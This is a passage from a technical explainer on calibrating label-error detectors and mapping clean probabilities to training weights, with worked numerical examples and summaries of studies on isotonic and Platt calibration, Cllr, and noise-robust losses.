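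Like other loss-based methods, the mixture treats hard examples as mislabelled. If 1,000 correctly labelled but unusual photographs have losses near 3, they count towards the corrupted curve and raise the estimated corruption rate. The fit can still look excellent, because the losses alone don't show whether a label is correct. Checking the labels of a small sample of high-loss examples would reveal the error.

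### Logistic calibration

Logistic calibration, also called Platt scaling, assumes that the log-likelihood ratio is a straight line in the score:

ln L = A × s + B.

The version in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (Brümmer and Doddington, 2013) keeps the evidence separate from the base rate. To fit A and B, it adds the log-odds of an assumed clean share to ln L, converts the sum into a clean probability, and minimises the log loss, averaged separately over the clean and the corrupted examples. The assumed share is not part of A or B, so the result can be used at any corruption rate.

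The two photographs from the first section had the same loss but margins of −0.85 and +1.35. With A = 0.9 and B = −0.6, for example, their likelihood ratios are 0.26 and 1.85.

A straight line has only two parameters, so it is easy to estimate from few examples, but it cannot fit everywhere if the true relationship is curved. Brümmer and Doddington tested which part of the range to favour, using about 120 million speaker-recognition scores for calibration and 80 million for evaluation. They measured errors at two high thresholds, where L is about 100 and 1,000. Fitting criteria that emphasized high thresholds did better there than ordinary logistic regression, but were less accurate at lower thresholds.

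Sample weights barely change above L = 10, so accuracy at L = 1,000 matters little. Logistic regression that gives the clean and corrupted groups equal total weight puts the most emphasis near L = 1, so it is a reasonable default.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression drops the straight line and assumes only that the clean probability never falls as the score rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes it. It sorts the checked examples by score, writes 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted, and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher scores has the lower average. Take ten examples, from lowest to highest score:

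0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.

The third and fourth values are out of order, so they merge into a group with an average of 0.5, and the fifth to seventh merge into a group with an average of 0.67. The fitted clean probabilities are therefore 0 for the first two examples, 0.5 for the next two, 0.67 for the next three and 1 for the last three. Dividing the odds in each group by the overall odds of 6 to 4 gives likelihood ratios of 0, 0.67, 1.33 and infinity.

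The infinite ratio is based on only three examples, which is one reason to limit the ratios that a small calibration set can produce. Isotonic regression also has a practical advantage, because applying any strictly increasing transformation to the score leaves the result unchanged. Calibrating the probability of the given label therefore gives the same result as calibrating its negative loss, whereas logistic calibration can give different results for these two scores.

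No other monotone map does better than the isotonic fit on the data used for fitting, by any standard measure of probability accuracy. But Brümmer and de Villiers found that logistic calibration usually performed better on independent test sets. Brümmer and Doddington later found that an interpolated isotonic fit did about as well on new data as their best straight-line fits, though they had a very large calibration set, which favours the more flexible method. With a few hundred checked examples, logistic calibration is the safer first choice.

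### A test against known ratios

Real data never come with true likelihood ratios, so Morrison (2015), in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, simulated data for which he could compute them. In forensic science, the ratio compares how likely a measurement is if it came from the suspect with how likely it is if it came from someone else in the relevant population. Morrison created a population of 1,000 sources, such as speakers, whose average measurements varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Repeated measurements of one source varied with a standard deviation of about 1. He then estimated likelihood ratios from 100 random samples, each with 30 measurements from each of 100 sources, and compared them with the true values for two suspects, whose averages were 0 and 2.

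A method that modelled the measurements directly and assumed the same spread for every source had a median error of 0.050 in the base-10 logarithm of L, so a typical estimate was off by about 12%. Estimating a separate spread for each source raised the error to 0.089, even though the spreads in the simulated population did differ. The extra parameters added more error through sampling noise than they removed by reducing bias.

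Morrison also tried a score that recorded only how far a measurement was from the suspect's average, and its error was 0.192. For the suspect with an average of 2, this score treats measurements of 0 and 4 alike, although 0 is common in the population and 4 is rare. From the distributions Morrison specified, their true ratios are roughly 0.3 and 1.5, so 0 suggests that the measurement came from someone else and 4 suggests that it came from the suspect. Cranmer and colleagues' theorem predicts this loss when examples with the same score have different true ratios.

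Morrison compared five ways of converting scores that also reflected how typical a measurement was: kernel densities, logistic regression, normal curves with equal variances, normal curves with separate variances, and pool-adjacent-violators. With a suitable conversion, these scores came reasonably close to the true likelihood ratios. Results varied between conversions, which he attributes partly to the methods' assumptions and how much data they need. Similarly, a detector score for a rare dog breed should account for the classifier's usually low confidence in correct labels of that breed.

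### Measuring the quality of likelihood ratios

The log-likelihood-ratio cost, Cllr, measures the quality of a set of likelihood ratios on examples whose status is known. Brümmer and de Villiers define it as

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/L) over clean examples + average of log₂(1 + L) over corrupted examples].

The cost increases when a clean example gets a low ratio or a corrupted example gets a high one. A perfect detector has a cost of 0, and a detector that always outputs L = 1 has a cost of 1. Clean and corrupted examples get equal weight as groups, so the corruption rate of the test set does not affect the expected cost.

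Part of the cost comes from poor discrimination and part from poor calibration. To separate them, an evaluator applies pool-adjacent-violators to the test examples themselves, using their true status, and recomputes the cost. The recomputed cost is the discrimination loss, because no monotone recalibration could reduce it further. The original cost minus the discrimination loss is the calibration loss.

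For the three bands of photographs, with ratios of 9, 0.25 and 0.07, Cllr is 0.46. All of it is discrimination loss, because the ratios match the counts exactly. Suppose an overconfident detector instead outputs the squares of these ratios, which are 81, 0.06 and 0.005. The ranking is the same, so the discrimination loss is still 0.46, but the total rises to 0.63 and the calibration loss is 0.17. If the detector outputs the fourth powers, the ranking is still correct but the total is 1.22, which is worse than the Cllr of 1 it would get by outputting L = 1 for every photograph.

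The split is less reliable on small test sets, where the isotonic fit partly follows random noise. This makes the discrimination loss look too small and the calibration loss too large. Brümmer and de Villiers use a rule of thumb of at least 30 errors of each kind at the threshold of interest, for both calibration and testing. In the photograph example, 10% of corrupted photographs reach the high band, so collecting 30 of them requires 300 corrupted photographs, or 1,500 photographs drawn at random and checked.

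### Changing the corruption rate

Checking a random sample is wasteful when corrupted examples are rare, so calibration sets often contain a higher proportion of them than the training data does. The calibrator's estimate of the probability that an example is clean then applies to the calibration set rather than the training data. The fix is to convert the probability to odds, divide by the clean-to-corrupted odds of the calibration set, and multiply by those of the training set.

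Suppose half of the calibration set is corrupted, and the calibrator gives an example a clean probability of 0.2. The example's odds of being clean are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the prior odds in the calibration set are 1, so the likelihood ratio L is 0.25/1 = 0.25. In a training set with 10% corruption, the prior odds of being clean are 9 to 1. Multiplying 9 by 0.25 gives odds of 2.25, so the clean probability is 2.25/3.25 ≈ 0.69 rather than 0.2.

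| Output of the calibrator (half corrupted) | L | Clean probability at 10% corruption | At 20% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Without the correction, the weights would be wrong by different factors, so rescaling them all by a constant could not fix them. At 10% corruption, an example in the last row would lose a tenth of its weight, while one in the first row would lose more than four fifths.

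An iterative procedure can estimate the training set's unknown corruption rate from the likelihood ratios. It starts with a guess, uses it to compute each example's clean probability, takes one minus the average of those probabilities as the new rate, and repeats. For the 10,000 photographs, a first guess of 50% leads to 31%, then 24%, then 22%, and the estimates converge to the true rate of 20%.

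The correction assumes that the two sets differ only in their proportions of clean and corrupted examples. Scores must have the same distribution among the clean examples of both sets, and likewise among the corrupted ones. Artificial label flips in the calibration set can break this assumption, because real mistakes tend to involve similar classes and are harder to detect. Retraining the detector's classifier on data with a different amount of noise can also break it, because its confidence will change.

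### Calibrating the classifier or the detector

Papers on label errors do not always distinguish between the calibration of a detector and that of the classifier behind it. The classifier outputs class probabilities, and it is calibrated if 70% of the photographs to which it assigns a 0.7 probability of "dog" show dogs. The detector outputs a clean probability, which is the probability that an example's label is correct, and it is calibrated if 70% of the examples with a clean probability of 0.7 have correct labels.

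The probability that a label is clean depends on the flip rate as well as the classifier's confidence, so a calibrated classifier is not automatically a calibrated detector. Suppose there are two classes, each with a flip rate of 20%, and the classifier's probabilities for the true classes are exactly right. If it gives the label on a photograph a probability of 0.5, the formulas of the previous section yield a clean probability of 0.8. If it gives the label 0.2, the clean probability is 0.5. Using the classifier's confidence directly as the weight would penalise doubtful photographs too heavily, because it ignores that most labels are right.

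Calibrating the classifier can improve the ranking of suspect examples, which a monotone recalibration of the detector score cannot do. Suppose a spam classifier underestimates the chance of spam, giving 0.3 when it should give 0.6. Messages labelled "spam" then receive confidence scores that are too low, and messages labelled "legitimate" receive scores that are too high. Correcting the classifier raises the first group's scores and lowers the second's, which changes how messages rank across the two groups but not within each group.

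### Calibrated classifiers as filters

Chibane and colleagues tested this kind of calibration on 19 text and tabular datasets, each with between 3% and 50% of its labels wrong. The errors came from automatic labelling rules, such as one that marks a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant". These errors are more realistic than random flips because they depend on the content of the example.

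The experiments used four detectors: the average margin during training, the loss after training, and two scores, CleanLab and Consensus, computed from groups of models not trained on the example. CleanLab averages these models' confidence in the given label, and Consensus counts how many of them predict it. All the models were linear classifiers, some with randomly generated nonlinear features. After calibrating each classifier on checked examples, the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of the training examples, and trained a final classifier on the rest. They chose the best settings on a clean validation set and measured the loss on a clean test set.

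With isotonic calibration, the test loss fell in 54 of the 76 detector-dataset combinations, stayed the same in 11 and rose in 11. With Platt scaling, it fell in 56, stayed the same in 12 and rose in 8. The improvement was statistically significant for all four detectors, but its size varied a lot. With the average-margin detector and isotonic calibration, the loss on Yelp reviews fell from 0.54 to 0.32, close to the 0.31 of a perfect filter, and accuracy averaged over the classes rose from 69% to 86%. On eight of the 19 datasets, the loss was the same to two decimals. Calibration helped most on datasets such as Yelp, where the uncalibrated filter did no better than using all the data.

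Calibration also stopped the filters from deleting a disproportionate share of examples from the smaller classes, bringing the deletion rate there close to the rate for all examples. In a dataset of text messages, about 90% of them legitimate, the five messages that the uncalibrated detector ranked as most suspect were all labelled "spam", and three of those labels were right. The calibrated detector's top five came from both classes and included three real errors, two of them spam messages labelled as legitimate. Calibration did little for the final classifier on that dataset, whose loss was 0.13 either way. A competing method that only shifts the average confidence of each class had little or no effect on the benchmark.

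The benefit appeared with a few dozen calibration examples and levelled off in the hundreds, far fewer than the 1,500 checked photographs in the earlier calculation. Filtering needs fewer because it only has to rank examples better, and a rough correction between the classes can achieve much of that. The earlier calculation estimated how often corrupted examples reach the highest scores, which requires seeing enough corrupted examples with those scores.

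Two features of the design limit how far the results generalise. First, the calibrated detectors had access to correct labels that the uncalibrated ones did not use for detection, so some of the gain may come from the extra information. Second, the models were linear, and a correction learned on held-out data would not fix a deep network's overconfidence in wrong labels it has memorised.

### Calibrating on corrupted labels

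Chibane and colleagues repeated their experiment with calibration labels from the same automatic rules as the training labels, so that both contained the same errors. The test losses were spread evenly around those of the uncalibrated detectors, so calibration did no significant harm but did not clearly help. This result is weaker than their conclusion that calibration is consistently beneficial regardless of noise in the calibration set.

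In *LWCAL*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reach a more negative conclusion, that standard calibrators can be unreliable when their labels are corrupted. They used nine two-class tasks, six based on small standard datasets and three synthetic. For each, they flipped 10% to 40% of the labels in both the training and calibration sets, either at the same rate in both classes or mostly in the positive class. The main experiment calibrated random forests (large collections of decision trees) across 432 combinations of task, noise and random seed, and used clean test labels.

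The main measure was the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The raw forests had an ECE of 0.188. Isotonic regression on the noisy labels reduced it to 0.147, while Platt scaling and the related method of beta calibration did not help. Isotonic regression on clean calibration labels reduced it to 0.057.

LWCal, the method the paper proposes, applies sample weights to the calibration set itself. It computes the loss of each calibration label under the classifier and gives labels with unusually high losses less influence on the isotonic fit. The weights follow an S-shaped curve: an example with the median loss gets 0.5, and no example gets less than 0.05. The ECE fell to 0.113 on average, but the benefit depended on the amount of noise:

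| Noise rate | Raw forest | Isotonic | LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.127 |
| 40% | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.198 |

At 40% noise, LWCal was worse than no calibration because the classifier's predictions had become a poor guide to which labels were wrong. LWCal also increased the log loss from 0.428 to 0.450 when most of the flipped labels belonged to positive examples. A more cautious variant reduced the log loss to 0.410 under those mostly positive flips. It gradually returns to the raw probabilities once more than 29% of the calibration labels contradict the classifier. Its thresholds came from pilot runs and all the noise was artificial, so they may need adjusting for other data.

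The two papers disagree partly because Chibane and colleagues measured the result of filtering, whereas Liu and colleagues measured the probabilities. Suppose labels flip at a rate of 20% in both classes. A calibrator fitted to them learns the noisy frequency, 0.2 + 0.6η, instead of the true probability η, so the ECE is high. But the same formula applies to both possible labels, so examples ranked by confidence in their given label stay in the same order as with clean calibration, and a filter would delete the same photographs.

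This can't be the whole explanation. If noisy calibration had preserved the ranking in Chibane and colleagues' experiment, it should have brought the same gains as clean calibration, and it did not. Errors from labelling rules can favour one class or one kind of text, which changes the ranking. The two papers' results also differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, clean calibration labels worked better than noisy ones, and in the LWCal experiments even isotonic regression on noisy labels improved on the raw forests. Graded weights depend on the size of each probability as well as the order, so the LWCal measure is more relevant to them. But neither paper measured the calibration of a detector's clean probabilities or trained a model with graded weights.

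### Several unreliable labels for each example

Calibrating the detector requires someone to check whether training labels are correct, and checkers make mistakes. Suppose a checker approves 90% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones. In a score band where 20% of the labels are correct, the checker approves 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. In a band where all the labels are wrong, the checker still approves 10%. Using the approval rate as the clean probability therefore produces the largest relative errors for examples that should receive almost no weight.

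If the checker's error rates are known, the correction is simple. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, replace each yes-or-no answer A with

U = (A − a) / (b − a),

where b is the chance of a "yes" when the truth is "yes", and a is the chance of a "yes" when the truth is "no". With b = 0.9 and a = 0.1, an approval counts as 1.125 and a rejection as −0.125. Individual values can lie outside the range from 0 to 1, but their average is right: the band with 26% approvals gets (0.26 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.2. A checker who approves 60% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones produces values of 3 and −2. The average is still right in the long run, but it takes many more examples to settle.

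When several people check each example, Hanada and Futami estimate the checkers' error rates from their answers alone. With three or more checkers, a two-component mixture of answer patterns recovers the rates. With two, the method also splits the examples into a high-score and a low-score group with different shares of true positives. The approval rates and joint approval rates in the two groups give six equations for six unknowns: two error rates per checker and the share of positives in each group. One checker's answers are not enough in general to estimate the rates.

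They tested the method on four tabular datasets, with two to four simulated annotators per example. The table shows the ECE (multiplied by 100) against the original labels when the calibrator is a simple histogram.

| Dataset | Before calibration | Fitted to averaged answers | Fitted to corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.58 | 9.17 | 0.80 |
| CreditDefault | 8.43 | 9.06 | 1.51 |
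| HMDA | 6.44 | 11.39 | 0.79 |
| MEPS | 10.65 | 10.56 | 2.39 |

Across 12 comparisons, which included Platt scaling and a one-parameter method called temperature scaling, calibration on the uncorrected answers increased the error in 11, and calibration on the corrected answers reduced it in 11. In the LWCal experiments, by contrast, isotonic regression reduced the error even though it was fitted to noisy labels. The difference is probably due to the classifiers being calibrated. Hanada and Futami trained theirs on the original labels, so fitting them to noisy answers moved them away from the truth. The random forests in the LWCal experiments were trained on noisy labels and were much less accurate to begin with.

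A second test used the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, reduced to animals and vehicles, with three answers per image. Calibrating on the average answer reduced the error against those answers but increased it against the reference labels. The correction increased the error against the human answers but reduced it against the reference labels. Evaluating only against the human answers would therefore have led to choosing the worse calibrator.

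The method assumes that checkers err independently given the true answer, and that their error rates do not vary with the score. Both assumptions are doubtful when the score comes from a label-error detector. An ambiguous photograph can mislead all three checkers at once, and detectors tend to give such photographs low scores. The estimated error rates would then be too high for clear photographs and too low for ambiguous ones. Having experts recheck a few dozen low-scoring examples would show whether this is happening.

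## Theory: monotone functions from score to weight

Under the simplest form of corruption, the correct weight is proportional to the clean probability c. Many methods use another function of the score, often because the score is uncalibrated. Nearly all of these functions are monotone, meaning they never give a more suspect example a larger weight.

A monotone map keeps the detector's ordering of the examples, including its mistakes. If the detector ranks a bird labelled "dog" above an unusual but correctly labelled dog, no monotone map can give the dog more weight than the bird. The map only sets how much of the total weight each part of the ordering gets. If c is calibrated, the expected share of weight on corrupted examples is no higher under any monotone map than in ordinary training, because the map moves weight towards examples that are more likely to be clean.

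### Five examples under different maps

Take five examples with clean probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. The main maps treat them as follows:

- The threshold is a filter that keeps every example with c above 0.5.
- The clean probability itself can be the weight.
- A power map uses c^γ. An exponent γ below 1 flattens the weights, and one above 1 sharpens them.
- The odds, c/(1 − c), grow without limit as c approaches 1, so they need a cap. With a cap of 10, the first example gets 10 instead of 99.
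- Rank weights depend only on an example's position in the order. Here they fall in equal steps from 1 to 0.2.

The table gives each example's percentage of the total weight. Multiplying each weight by 1 − c, adding up the results and dividing by the total weight gives the expected corrupted share.

| Map | c = 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | Corrupted share | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
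| Equal weights | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 43% | 5.0 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 17% | 3.0 |
| Clean probability | 35 | 32 | 21 | 11 | 2 | 21% | 3.6 |
| Power, γ = 0.5 | 29 | 27 | 22 | 16 | 6 | 29% | 4.3 |
| Power, γ = 2 | 44 | 36 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 13% | 2.9 |
| Odds, capped at 10 | 48 | 43 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9% | 2.4 |
| Rank | 33 | 27 | 20 | 13 | 7 | 27% | 4.1 |

The odds have the lowest corrupted share, but that doesn't make them the best choice. Putting all the weight on the first example would lower the share to 1%, but the model would then learn from a single photograph.

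Suppose each example stands for a group of 100 photographs. The groups then contain 99, 90, 60, 30 and 5 clean photographs, 284 in all. The third group has 21% of the clean photographs and gets 21% of the weight when weighted by c, but only 7% with the capped odds. The fourth group has 11% of the clean photographs, and the capped odds give it 2% of the weight. If the lower groups contain the blurred photographs or the uncommon breeds, weighting by the odds trains the model on a distribution in which these are very rare. Using the raw likelihood ratio L as a weight causes the same error, since the odds are L multiplied by the constant (1 − ε)/ε. The cap reduces the excess weight at the top but leaves the weights in the middle unchanged.

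### A second argument for the clean probability

Chiu, Wang and Kominers (2020), in *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion*, arrive at the same weights by minimising variance. They assume that the losses are independent and equally variable, and that the average loss on corrupted examples is the same constant for every model. The constant doesn't affect which model is best, so they set it to zero. The sum of the weighted losses divided by Σ cᵢwᵢ is then an unbiased estimate of the clean loss, whatever the weights, and its variance is proportional to

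Σ wᵢ² / (Σ cᵢwᵢ)².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance is smallest when the weights are proportional to c. The minimum is quite flat. For the five examples, the variance is 2% above the minimum with rank weights, 4% with either power, 9% with the threshold, 14% with the capped odds and 39% with equal weights. By this argument, the exact shape of the map matters much less than using a map instead of equal weights.

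The argument makes two strong assumptions, though. Chiu and colleagues say that the average loss on corrupted examples is constant under uniform noise, but this is false for cross-entropy, the usual loss −ln p. If a label is drawn uniformly at random from ten classes, a model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has an average loss of 2.3, while one that gives a single class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each has an average loss of 4.2. The argument also treats all clean examples as draws from the same distribution, whatever their scores, so it does not account for the harm that the odds do to the middle groups. Importance weighting needs neither assumption and gives a better reason for using c.

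### Flattening exponents

The flattening exponent comes from work on covariate shift, where the labels are right but the mix of inputs differs between training and use. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) credits it to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Importance weights can vary enormously here, which lowers the ESS. Raising every weight to a power γ between 0 and 1 reduces the variation. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) explains that γ = 0 is ordinary training, which is stable but converges to the wrong answer, while γ = 1 converges to the right answer but is unstable. The best value for a finite sample may lie in between, and Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* where an intermediate exponent has a smaller error than either extreme.

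Flattening is harder to justify for corrupted labels. The clean probability never exceeds 1, so there are no huge weights to shrink, and flattening gives wrong labels more weight. In the table, an exponent of 0.5 raises the ESS from 3.6 to 4.3, but also raises the corrupted share from 21% to 29%.

An exponent also does not repair a bad estimate. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* points out that if the density ratio is poorly estimated, every flattened version of it is unreliable too. Even if the detector is only overconfident, an exponent is the wrong correction. Suppose a detector doubles every ln L, and the corruption rate is 20%. A stated c of 0.05 should be corrected to 0.31, and a stated c of 0.99 to 0.95. Taking square roots instead gives 0.22 and 0.995, which moves the second value in the wrong direction. If checked examples are available, it is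 better to use them to recalibrate the detector than to tune an exponent.

### When only the ranking can be trusted

The maps differ in how accurate the score must be. Weighting by c or a power of it requires accurate probabilities. A threshold at c = 0.5 requires only that c cross 0.5 where the true probability does. Rank weights, and a threshold that keeps a fixed share of the examples, depend only on the order of the scores, so any increasing transformation of the score leaves the weights unchanged.

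The maps respond differently to two kinds of miscalibration. If the detector doubles the log-odds of all five examples, the threshold and rank weights stay the same, but under weighting by c the fourth example's share falls from 11% to 5%. If the detector is instead calibrated for too high a corruption rate and divides all the odds by four, the third example's reported c drops from 0.6 to 0.27, and the threshold at 0.5 discards it. This second error doesn't affect uncapped odds weights, because dividing every weight by four leaves each example's share unchanged. Uncapped odds are the only probability-based map that doesn't require the corruption rate, but a single example with c = 0.99 would get 90% of the weight here.

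A different weakness of rank weights is that they don't depend on how many examples are corrupted. In a data set without any errors, the lowest-ranked example would still count a fifth as much as the highest. If the score is uncalibrated but there is a rough estimate ε of the corruption rate, keeping the top 1 − ε fraction of the examples is reasonable. This removes about as many examples as are corrupted, but it may remove some clean examples and keep some corrupted ones.

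### Deriving a map from an objective

The maps so far were chosen by hand. Kumar and Amid (2021), in *Constrained Instance and Class Reweighting for Robust Learning under Label Noise*, derive theirs from an optimisation problem. Their starting point, as *Constrained Reweighting for Training Deep Neural Nets with Noisy Labels* (Kumar and Amid, 2022) explains, is the familiar link between wrong labels and high losses. For each batch of n examples, the method chooses the weights that

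minimise Σ wᵢℓᵢ, subject to wᵢ ≥ 0, Σ wᵢ = 1 and D(w, u) ≤ δ.

Here u assigns every example a weight of 1/n, and the divergence D measures how far the chosen weights are from u. Without the last constraint, all the weight would go to the example with the smallest loss. With δ = 0, the weights would stay equal.

A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ wᵢ ln(nwᵢ). The solution then takes three steps:

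1. Attach a multiplier λ to the limit on D and a multiplier μ to the condition that the weights sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero gives ℓᵢ + λ(ln(nwᵢ) + 1) + μ = 0.
2. Solve for the weight: wᵢ = (1/n) exp(−1 − (ℓᵢ + μ)/λ). This is always positive, so the condition wᵢ ≥ 0 takes care of itself.
3. Choose μ so that the weights sum to 1. The factors shared by all examples cancel, leaving

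wᵢ = exp(−ℓᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−ℓⱼ/λ).

If the loss ℓ is −ln p, where p is the classifier's probability for the given label, then exp(−ℓ/λ) equals p^(1/λ), so the optimisation applies a power map to the classifier's confidence. Values of λ above 1 flatten the confidence and values below 1 sharpen it. In principle δ determines λ, but Kumar and Amid tune λ directly.

Other divergences produce maps with other shapes. They have the form Σ uᵢ f(wᵢ/uᵢ), where f is convex, and the first step then gives f′(nwᵢ) = −(ℓᵢ + μ)/λ for every positive weight. Since f′ never decreases, a higher loss cannot lead to a larger weight, so every such map is monotone within a batch. The table applies three of these maps to a batch of three photographs with losses of 0.05, 1.2 and 3.9.

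| Divergence | Weight proportional to | Loss 0.05 | Loss 1.2 | Loss 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler, λ = 1 | exp(−ℓ) | 75% | 24% | 2% |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler, μ = 1 | 1/(ℓ + 1) | 59% | 28% | 13% |
| Pearson χ², μ = 3 | 3 − ℓ, or 0 if negative | 62% | 38% | 0% |

The reverse divergence becomes infinite if any weight reaches zero, so even the most suspect photograph keeps some influence. The Pearson divergence allows zero weights, and its map has both a slope and a cut-off. For weights that sum to 1, it equals ½(n/ESS − 1), where ESS is the effective sample size, so limiting the divergence to δ keeps the ESS at or above n/(1 + 2δ). The map in the last row therefore gives the smallest possible weighted loss at a given ESS.

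The derivation explains the shape of the weights but does not show that they are correct. Neither the clean probability nor the corruption rate appears in the problem, and a low weighted loss is useful only if low-loss examples are clean. Normalising within each batch also means that a photograph can get a higher weight than one with a lower loss in another batch. With λ = 1, a photograph with a loss of 1.2 gets a weight of 0.94 when the only other photograph in its batch has a loss of 3.9. Two photographs with losses of 0.05 in a batch of their own get 0.5 each, although both are less suspect. Large batches reduce this problem because the mix of losses varies less from batch to batch. Kumar and Amid report higher accuracy on images with artificial label noise.

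### Implicit maps in noise-robust losses

Some methods change the loss function and never mention weights, but the new loss often contains a monotone map. Generalized cross-entropy is the clearest case. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, define it as

(1 − p^q)/q, with 0 < q ≤ 1.

As q approaches 0 this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and q = 1 gives 1 − p, which is equivalent to the mean absolute error. The derivative with respect to p is −p^(q−1) for the new loss and −1/p for cross-entropy. Dividing the first by the second gives p^q, so

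gradient of the new loss = p^q × gradient of cross-entropy.

Training with this loss is the same as training with cross-entropy and a sample weight of p^q, recomputed at every step and treated as a constant when taking the gradient. With q = 0.7, an example has a weight of 0.04 if the classifier gives its label a probability of 0.01. Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a truncated version, which is constant when p is below a threshold (0.5 in their experiments), so examples below the threshold have zero gradient and get no weight. Most probabilities are far below 0.5 at the start of training, and Zhang and Sabuncu warn that applying the threshold from the beginning would discard most of the data.

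Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, give the same loss a different weight, p^q(1 − p), which isn't monotone. They measure the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the margin between the given label and all the others. For cross-entropy this is 1 − p, which shrinks as the model fits the example better. Multiplying it by p^q gives their formula. The table shows both quantities for q = 0.7.

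| Probability of the given label | Weight on cross-entropy | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy pulls hardest on the labels it finds least plausible, while the new loss pulls hardest on those near p = 0.41.

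This view also explains why robust losses can fail on clean data. With 1 − p as the loss, the pull is p(1 − p). Ou and Zhang's approximation for the average margin in an untrained network gives an initial pull of about 0.06 with ten classes and 0.006 with 100. On CIFAR-100 without added noise, their network reached 71.0% test accuracy with cross-entropy and 9.9% with the mean absolute error. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 93.0% and 91.9%. The weights on CIFAR-100 were so small that the network barely learned before the learning rate became too low. A map that looks sensible for a trained classifier can therefore keep an untrained one from learning much.

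Pretrained language models start with better probabilities, at least on familiar material. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same family of losses to fine-tuning, where the classifier predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 22.7% with cross-entropy and 36.5% with 1 − p. Cross-entropy restricted to tokens with a probability of at least 0.2 reached 38.2%. A rank-based threshold also helped. A smaller version of the model did better when trained on only the 10% of tokens with the highest probabilities than when trained on all of them. These gains don't prove that the ignored tokens were wrong.

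The result reversed on figfont puzzles, a type of text puzzle missing from the pretraining data. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of them after training with cross-entropy and none after training with 1 − p. Language models give the correct answers to such puzzles an average token probability of about 0.01 before fine-tuning, so the implicit weights almost stopped the model from learning. On medical questions, where the average was about 0.5, the two losses performed similarly. The implicit map treats low confidence as evidence of an error, but the model may not have learned the material yet.

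### When monotonicity is the wrong restriction

Using a single map for all examples assumes that a given score implies the same clean probability for every example. Suppose 30% of the photographs labelled "animal" are mislabelled, but only 5% of those labelled "vehicle" are. An animal with L = 1 then has a clean probability of 0.70, while a vehicle with L = 0.25 has one of 0.83. The vehicle should get more weight despite its lower score, but no monotone map of L shared by both classes can give it more. Converting scores to clean probabilities separately for each class, and then applying one map to c, solves the problem.

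MW-Net uses a trusted set to train a small neural network that maps loss to weight. Shu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), who also developed MW-Net, report in *CMW-Net* that it learned a map that increased with the loss when 40% of the labels were wrong and the flips depended on the class. The losses of clean and corrupted examples almost overlapped in that case. Increasing maps are normal for data with rare classes, where a high loss often marks an example from a small class, but with wrong labels they give more weight to mislabelled examples. CMW-Net sorts the classes into three groups by size and learns a separate map for each group. This helps if classes of similar size have similar noise, which seems plausible when one-way flips enlarge some classes and shrink others, but need not hold elsewhere.

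The same score can also mean different things for different examples. IDFT, one of several token-weighting rules listed in *PriFT* (2026), raises p to the power exp(−(ln p + H)), where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. The labels of the two photographs in the first section both had a probability of 0.30, so a function of p alone would give them the same weight. IDFT gives a weight of 0.11 if the other 0.70 goes to a single class and 0.63 if it is spread evenly over nine classes.

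Rare clean examples are harder to protect from low weights, because they can look like errors on everything the detector measures. Chiu and colleagues imagine a training set of airplanes with a single photograph labelled "bird". It may be the only bird or a mislabelled airplane, and a method that resists label noise must favour the second explanation. They tested this with 4,500 airplanes and 9, 24 or 99 times fewer automobiles, all correctly labelled. Self-adaptive training, which weights examples by the model's confidence and gradually replaces their labels with its predictions, recognised automobiles much less well than ordinary training did. The decline began when the method started to replace labels, so the weights were probably not the main cause. Still, a monotone map of the same confidence would also favour the airplanes. Avoiding this requires information beyond the score, such as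 having a person check the lowest-ranked automobiles.

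## Theory and simulation: what caps and floors do

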